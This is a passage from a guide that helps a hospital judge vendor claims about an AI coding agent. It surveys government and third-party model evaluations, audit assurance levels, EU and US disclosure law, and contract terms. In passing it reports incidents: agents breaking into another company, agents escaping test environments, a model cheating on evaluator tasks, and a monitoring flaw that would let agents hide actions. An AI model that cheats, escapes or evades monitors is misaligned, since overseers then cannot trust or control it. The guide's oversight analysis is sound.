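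In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated networks, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

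Official scores for the same model also vary a little between reports. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gives it 21.4%. A difference that small between two models is weak evidence that one is better, especially if the scores come from different reports.

NIST also has a newer programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which addresses contamination. Under the plan NIST (2026) published in July, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests itself, so developers don't get the data. NIST intends to publish a leaderboard with each model's scores and their uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

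AITE began with three tests and results for one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the tests as image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't measure how well coding agents perform. The hospital could apply to contribute its own dataset, but NIST will accept very few in the first phase.

### Whether CAISI still publishes

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while officials put a new executive order into effect. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which includes a White House statement that neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator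 Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish. The order also set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, according to the letter, so buyers won't see those results.

The instruction, whatever its terms, didn't stop publication completely. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, although it cites a market value from 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. Both concern Chinese models, and the administration directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of those. The halt may therefore have applied mainly to American models, but no public document confirms this.

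CAISI may also have narrowed what it reports. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered these topics, but the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't.

In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

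AP's statement is too broad if it includes guidance and test-building. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's 24 November request for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the Kimi K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, appears to be the latest the centre has published on a named model. The hospital shouldn't count on a new one covering Agent A before the ninety-day approval runs out.

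## Judging how much an outside assessment adds

CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without asking permission because anyone can download it for free. Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders need the developer's consent, and have to accept its terms, to examine one before release or without its filters. If a vendor tells the hospital that a third party tested Agent A's model, the hospital has to find out what those terms were.

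Outside assessments vary a great deal. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models work against their developers, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. A vendor could call either arrangement "third-party testing".

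### Five questions about the terms

The hospital should ask who chose the tests, which versions of the model the assessor saw, whether the assessor could remove the safeguards, who paid, and who could edit or block the report.

The choice of tests depends on what the developer wanted from the assessor. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's work by rerunning its tests or following its reasoning from results to conclusion. In a *robustness* assessment, the assessor uses its own methods. In *supplementation*, outside experts design tests for the developer's internal use. Supplementation may improve a test, but it doesn't check the developer's claims, so the hospital should give the rating little extra credit if an outside specialist only helped write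 the questions.

An assessor may see the public product, one late version or several versions from different stages of training. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. The hospital most needs an assessor who saw the version it is going to buy.

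An assessor who can't remove a model's safeguards may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a launch candidate and a "railfree" variant. The railfree variant beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on a task about DNA synthesis screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous sequences. It found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. An assessor with access only to the protected version might have missed this.

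Payment can bias an assessment even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may expect a favorable report to bring more work or continued access. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that an evaluator may struggle to stay below such a limit.

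A developer that controls publication can commission several assessments and publish only a favorable one. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If the developer hires three who work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The hospital should therefore ask how many outside assessments the developer commissioned and whether it published them all.

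### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so an auditor could reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. AALs are easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASLs, which refer to sets of safeguards. The last two columns of the table give Brundage and colleagues' January estimates and what an auditor could still miss.

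| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, the model's written reasoning, filters that the auditor can switch off, written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, some attempts to break safeguards, a few interviews | Possible now | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
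| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, sample logs, full safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that customers get the model under audit | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
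| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including facilities at short notice, for several separate teams | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

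An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. Their conclusions should be worded to reflect this difference. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. The second conclusion would give the hospital's committee a much better reason to believe the claim "upper tier not reached".

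More access and time help evaluators reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. The model's written reasoning can help them distinguish a refusal from a real inability, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can make measurements less noisy. With more time, evaluators can also find faults in their own setup and rerun the tests.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the two higher levels several million dollars a year. A hospital can't commission an audit like this, so it depends on whatever assessment the developer has arranged.

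Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to find fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Anyone who relies on an audit from 2026 is therefore still trusting that the developer did not deceive the auditor.

### A sound audit can mislead a buyer

An auditor may be right about everything it examined and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four kinds.

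*Configuration drift* is the kind most likely to affect the hospital. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks in March testing Agent A, which has a strict filter on outgoing data and can't open web pages. The auditor hides malicious instructions in test files and finds that the agent never sends patient data outside the system. In May, the developer gives the agent a web browser, loosens the filter to reduce false alarms, and starts sending long jobs to a cheaper model. The vendor still sells it under the same name and advertises it as "independently audited". By the time the hospital buys it in June, instructions hidden on a web page might make the agent send out laboratory results. The audit report is still accurate about the version tested in March, but it doesn't cover the version the hospital bought.

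The hospital can also cause drift, for instance by connecting the agent to its messaging system. To guard against both sources of drift, the committee should compare the configuration in the audit report with the one it will use, including the model version, system prompt, filters, routing between models, tools and memory. If the report doesn't describe the configuration, the committee can't tell whether the findings apply. An AAL-2 audit offers some protection because the auditor checks that the tested model is the deployed one, but the next update can change the deployed model.

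The other three errors can occur even if nothing changes:

- *Portfolio blindness* means auditing a company's best-known or best-behaved system and overlooking riskier ones. The auditor may have tested the public chat product, while the hospital gets a version adapted for the vendor.
- *Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to write an attack program but supply each piece of it when other software divides the job into innocent-looking requests.
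- *Boundary mismatch* means judging a company's security by its product. A developer may protect its customer interface well but store the model itself carelessly. A thief who copies the model can then use it against the hospital without any of the safeguards in the audit report.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company. This makes sense for a regulator, but the hospital has a narrower question. A modest audit of the product it is buying may help it more than a broad audit that barely mentions that product.

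### Who decides when outsiders are needed

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier AI, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and readers need expertise to interpret them. They add that companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

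Outside auditors have a mixed record too, as the same authors acknowledge. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also note that the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors don't promise. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work if auditing spreads. Transparency alone still isn't enough, because a buyer can't see the confidential evidence. But given these problems, an audit shouldn't replace disclosure of details that pose no security risk, such as the number of test runs.

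The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", but says it should complement internal work, not replace it. The Forum points out that a developer's own staff know the systems best, few outside organizations can do rigorous, secure work, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Replicating tests takes time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. The Forum therefore suggests matching the depth of an assessment to the risk, so targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

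The developer decides whether a model is far from a threshold, which is often the claim a buyer wants checked. A developer with weak tests could conclude in good faith that its model needs little outside scrutiny. Security concerns are real but probably manageable. *Expanding External Access* lists precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, escorts and on-site reading rooms. The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve, and it is a good reason to start with the most capable models.

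Evaluators complain about the power AI companies have over them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

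These ties are partly unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Evaluators that depend on developers have also published findings unwelcome to them, including METR's on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can trust evaluators' independence more easily when they criticize a developer than when they praise it, because readers can't see what an evaluator left out to protect its access.

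### Promises and results by December 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires enough technical access to assess the property in question, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. SecureBio bases its own published principles on it. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator can't force a developer to meet it. When SecureBio got four business days with Astra, AEF-1 helped readers see how short that was, but it didn't get SecureBio more time.

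In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partnership on 18 September. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

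Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator because it already does business with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a security product that runs on Anthropic's Claude and an existing partnership to train 30,000 people on Claude. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. Critics have questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's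 investors and staff.

OpenAI had already run a small trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

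OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators, METR and Redwood, weren't free to disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI expanded it during their visit. Changes to a system can make an assessment's bad findings out of date as well as its good ones.

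On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
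- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These arrangements give assessors much more access than a few days with an interface, but less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice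 of partners but concludes that the program doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge.

The rules on what evidence an assessor can publish matter as much as those on access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, says OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo offers for them. Apollo also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions it worked under, so readers should at least learn about the main restrictions.

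Apollo's pilot is much like an AAL-2 audit because it lasts four months and includes access to training runs, but it covers only one kind of risk. None of the four assessors has announced plans to check a capability tier, so even excellent reports from all of them would leave the hospital without outside support for the claim "upper tier not reached".

They also weren't due by early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, and a six-week pilot that began that day would end on 25 December. Apollo's pilot would run into March. The summer trial had produced public findings, but it took place before the September promises. Accenture's work at Anthropic appears to have produced no public findings so far.

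In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. This pledge is harder to measure, because the wording could cover both an auditor who spends a year inside a company and an evaluator who spends a week with an interface. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping the pledge, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Anthropic's deal with Accenture came before the accord, so it isn't evidence that the accord changed anything.

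Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. The body was still under discussion in mid-September.

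Such a body could give buyers the comparable results they badly need. But if the developers governed it, it would fail another condition in the researchers' letter, that frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior on their own. She also wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

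### One assessment graded

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026 shows how a buyer can use the questions and levels together.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the tests? | METR, which used its own suite of software tasks |
| Which versions did it see? | The final version and a "railfree" version |
| Could it remove the safeguards? | Probably, to judge by the name of the second version |
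| Who paid? | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products |
| Who could edit or block the report? | OpenAI's communications and legal team, which had to approve the post |

OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR's list of what it received doesn't include staff interviews, internal logs or decision records. The evaluation is therefore closest to AAL-1, though it may fall slightly short because an AAL-1 auditor would also interview key staff about how the company makes decisions.

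A buyer can rely most on the finding that Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. METR saw this in tests it had chosen itself, and the company that approved publication had reason to prefer a better result. If Agent A runs on Sol, the hospital has one more reason to keep a programmer checking each repair.

METR's judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models deserves more caution, because METR couldn't base it on its own time-horizon measurement. An AAL-1 evaluation also can't rule out abilities that better elicitation would reveal.

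The hospital learns almost nothing from the evaluation about whether OpenAI's safeguards work in the product it is buying, or whether the vendor has changed the configuration since June. The evaluation also doesn't support a cybersecurity tier, and neither does SecureBio's biology assessment of the same model. The committee could write "METR, about AAL-1, June 2026, software tasks" next to the model's name and leave the space for outside evidence on the tier blank.

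## Obtaining evidence through law, procurement rules and contracts

The committee's record lacks outside evidence on Agent A's tier. The developer probably holds documents that would help fill this gap. Regulators can demand many of them, but a hospital usually can't, so it needs to know what customers are already entitled to by law and what it has to negotiate for.

### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

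The European Union's AI Act treats companies differently depending on their place in the supply chain. The developer is the *provider* of the model. Agent A's vendor, which builds a product on the model, is a *downstream provider*. A hospital that only uses the product is a *deployer* and has the weakest claim to information about the model.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results. The developer must give this to the EU's AI Office and national authorities if they ask (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, it must also describe in detail how the developer evaluated the model, including the criteria, measures and results,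 and any adversarial testing the developer did. A reader with this documentation could probably fill most of the blocking gaps in a system card.

Downstream providers get less documentation. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, its licence, its architecture, the size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to build on it. The item closest to evaluation is information on the type and origin of the data used for testing, "where applicable", and the annex doesn't mention test results.

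A vendor can still argue for more information, because Annex XII sets a minimum. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the information should let downstream providers understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Developers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information needed for this understanding, normally within 14 days, but they may withhold trade secrets.

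The vendor should therefore tie each question to its own product. "Which harness produced the 78%, and does our agent use the same one?" clearly concerns integration. The developer can more easily decline a request for the cyberattack test's prompts, although the vendor could reasonably ask how the testers counted refusals.

| Information | AI Office | Vendor building on the model | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
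| Intended tasks, licence, technical limits | On request | Yes | If public, or if the vendor passes it on |
| Type and origin of test data | On request | Yes, where applicable | If public, or if the vendor passes it on |
| Evaluation results | On request | Not listed, but the vendor can ask | If public, or if a contract provides for it |
| Evaluation methods for the most capable models | On request | Not listed, but the vendor can ask | If public, or if a contract provides for it |

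A hospital that built its own agent on the model and ran it under its own name might count as a downstream provider, and could then send the questions itself.

The Code also has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each such model and publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks. Martino Lena points out that the Code largely lets developers define what is relevant, so a developer can comply while disclosing little.

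### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

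According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though developers have to report them, so even a regulator with legal powers can evidently have incomplete information.

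Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

None of this gives the hospital a test file, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential business information. But it does give the vendor some leverage, because the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A developer that ignores a reasonable question therefore risks a complaint to an authority that can fine it.

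### What American states make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is more useful to a buyer because it makes developers publish some of their findings. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them. They must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

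When a large developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. If Agent A's developer is covered, the committee can immediately look for this report, which may be the system card with a different title.

SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer does not have to disclose its test harness, token budget or number of runs. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds. This can include large cyberattacks but would not include corrupted laboratory results at one hospital. The law may therefore provide evidence about the "upper tier not reached" claim, but not about the 78% figure.

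SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. If a card omits the elicitation method and mentions no redaction, the hospital can ask whether the developer removed the method under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so the version the legislature passed that June is out of date. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The incident reports go to officials, so the hospital shouldn't expect to receive them.

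Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would add more than another summary by the developer.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Such rules could help a buyer judge an assessor, but they wouldn't reveal how a developer tested its model. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so a buyer should check the final text and status of either bill before citing it in a contract. SB 53 may also change, because it requires California's technology department to review its definitions every year.

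### How the federal government buys

Federal agencies have more bargaining power than a hospital, and their purchasing rules show what a strong buyer asks for. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI. The tests are to cover performance, security and functionality in agencies' real work.

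GSA adds that CAISI will help it select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement includes a commitment to publish scores for named models. A hospital might use a checklist from the program, but it can't expect an assessment of Agent A.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the broader rules in a series of memoranda. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, by a research organization, summarizes three of them:

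- M-25-21 covers high-impact uses, such as those where AI output is a principal basis for decisions about safety or legal rights. Agencies must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment that includes independent review and a signed risk acceptance.
- M-25-22 covers purchasing. Agencies should test products as far as practicable, and use their own data, which the vendor can't see, for continuing independent evaluation. If the vendor runs the tests, the results should be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce where practicable.
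- M-26-04 covers purchases of large language models. It sets a minimum of an acceptable-use policy, available model, system or data cards, user resources and a way to give feedback. Agencies may ask for more, but should avoid demanding highly sensitive material such as a model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

Large developers already publish most of the documents in that minimum, so a buyer benefits more from the permission to request others. M-25-22 is stricter about reproducible results, and few system cards would satisfy it. But the phrase "where practicable" lets a vendor refuse and lets an agency in a hurry accept the refusal.

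The memoranda don't bind a regional hospital, but it can copy their requirements into its own request for proposals. Testing with its fifty old scripts would already satisfy part of M-25-22, provided the vendor hasn't seen them. Federal agencies are still learning to use these rules. TAIRC cites an April 2026 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from them. One office might therefore never hear about a good testing clause that another had negotiated.

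### What banks do with models they can't open

Banks have long bought credit-scoring and risk models whose workings the seller keeps secret. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, said in guidance that they expected banks to validate such models even without the code, and to remain responsible for how they used them.

The guidance said the vendor should explain the product's design and intended use, and provide test results along with the model's limitations and assumptions. The bank should check that the model suited its own business, record any adjustments and compare predictions with what happened. If it couldn't see the code, it should rely more on testing how the outputs changed with the inputs, and on comparing the model with others. It should also keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if the vendor withdrew the product.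 A bank today has to check what its supervisors have issued since, including whether the current text covers generative AI.

The hospital can use the same division of work. It could change one field in a script's input and check whether Agent A's repair still works, or give the same job to Agent B and examine every difference between the two agents' results. Neither check requires the developer's permission to inspect the model's internals.

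The precedent is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A credit model makes thousands of predictions, and within a few years the bank knows which borrowers defaulted. The hospital will have no comparable record to show whether Agent A could take over a network. Banks also have more leverage in negotiation because they can tell a vendor that their supervisor expects them to obtain the evidence, whereas a hospital would have to demand it on its own authority.

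### Terms to put in the contract

A contract can give the hospital rights that the law doesn't. The wording below is a plain-language starting point for its lawyers. Annex 1 would describe the product's configuration, and Annex 2 would give each rating in full, in the developer's exact words.

| Term | Plain wording | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Named version | The vendor will supply the model version, harness, filters, tools and routing listed in Annex 1. | The hospital can check whether the rated system is the one it bought. |
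| Evaluation file | Within 14 days, the vendor will show the hospital or its chosen assessor, in confidence, how the developer reached each rating in Annex 2. | The hospital can close blocking gaps without exposing secrets to the public. |
| Notice of changes | The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing anything in Annex 1, and will report a changed tier or safety level within two working days of learning of it. | The hospital can retest before a new version touches patient records. |
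| Right to test | The hospital may test the product with its own methods, including simulated attacks on its own copy, and may share the results. | A contractor can probe the agent without breaking the terms of use. |
| Accuracy of statements | The vendor warrants that the statements in Annex 2 are accurate and not misleading, and that it has a reasonable basis for them. | A claim from a system card becomes a promise with a remedy. |
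| Suspension | The hospital may switch the product off, and stop paying, while the parties investigate an incident, a change or a disputed rating. | Staff don't have to keep using a doubtful tool because the hospital has paid for it. |
| Exit | If the vendor breaks these terms, or the named version is no longer available, the hospital may leave with a refund for unused time and its data, logs and settings in a usable form. | The hospital has a credible alternative to accepting a change. |

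The vendor will need an exception to the 30-day notice period for urgent security fixes, which it could install at once and explain the next day. Otherwise, the hospital could be running software with a known vulnerability during the notice period.

The accuracy term is the hardest to obtain, because the vendor didn't run the tests and may never have seen them. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to warrant that it has copied the developer's statements correctly, passed on everything it received about them and knows of no reason to doubt them. This would cover a case where a salesperson shortened "could not rule out High" to "not High", but it wouldn't protect the hospital if the developer's tests were poor.

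Even with a full warranty, the hospital may recover little of its loss. If it pays $60,000 a year, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and an incident costs $2 million, it would recover 3%. The hospital should negotiate a higher cap if it can, but the main value of the warranty is that a false statement lets it end the contract. The ratings also have to be in the annex, because many contracts exclude statements made elsewhere, such as in a system card on the developer's website.

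The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises public buyers to write rollback (a return to the previous version) and incident response into their contracts. Rollback would be a better remedy for a bad update than exiting the contract, but a vendor can offer it only while the developer still runs the old model. The exit term therefore has to cover the model's retirement as well as the vendor's own failures.

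The confidentiality terms should protect prompts and test questions but not prevent a hospital from disclosing a danger. A hospital that learns from the evaluation file that Agent A can leak patient data must be free to tell a regulator, and preferably other hospitals.

If the vendor will accept only a few terms, the hospital should first ask for notice of model changes and a right to exit the contract. Its ninety-day approval ends when the model changes, so the committee needs to be told when that happens. The hospital might learn more from an evaluation file, but only if it can find someone who can interpret it.

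### Buyers with little bargaining power

A regional hospital may get none of this, because many vendors offer small customers a standard contract and would rather lose the sale than change it. TAIRC suggests that small public agencies reuse government-wide resources, share evaluation infrastructure, limit what they use the system for, or have the vendor support testing. The hospital can take similar steps with other hospitals.

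*Pooled testing* lowers the cost for each customer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, or $5,000 to $10,000 each if 60 hospitals share it. The developer would still have to agree to give the group an unfiltered model, but 60 customers together are harder to refuse, and the developer would have to answer their questions only once.

A pool could test ordinary performance without the developer's consent if the terms of use allow it. If each of 60 hospitals contributed 20 old scripts, the pool would have 1,200 tasks. For an agent that repairs 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points, compared with about 12 points for one hospital's 50 scripts. The real margin would be somewhat larger because scripts from the same hospital resemble each other. Members would first have to remove patient data and hold some scripts back.

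An intermediary could negotiate the seven terms once on behalf of many buyers. American hospitals already buy supplies through group purchasing organizations, and a cloud company that resells several models has more influence over developers than any single customer does. But an intermediary may have a conflict of interest, because vendors' fees fund many purchasing groups and a reseller earns more when customers buy. The hospital should ask how the intermediary earns its money, as it would ask an outside assessor.

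With a *shared attestation*, one assessor reads the evaluation file in confidence and gives every customer the same signed statement. Companies already share security audit reports this way. For Agent A, the statement would have to cover the cyberattack tests behind "upper tier not reached", and each customer would still have to check that it applied to its own configuration. A mistake by the assessor would affect every customer that relied on the statement.

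A hospital with no group to join can still send the vendor five written questions before signing and keep the answers. The vendor may decline to put the answers in the contract, but if an employee writes "yes, the tested version is the one you will get", someone can later check that statement.

### When a rating turns out to be false

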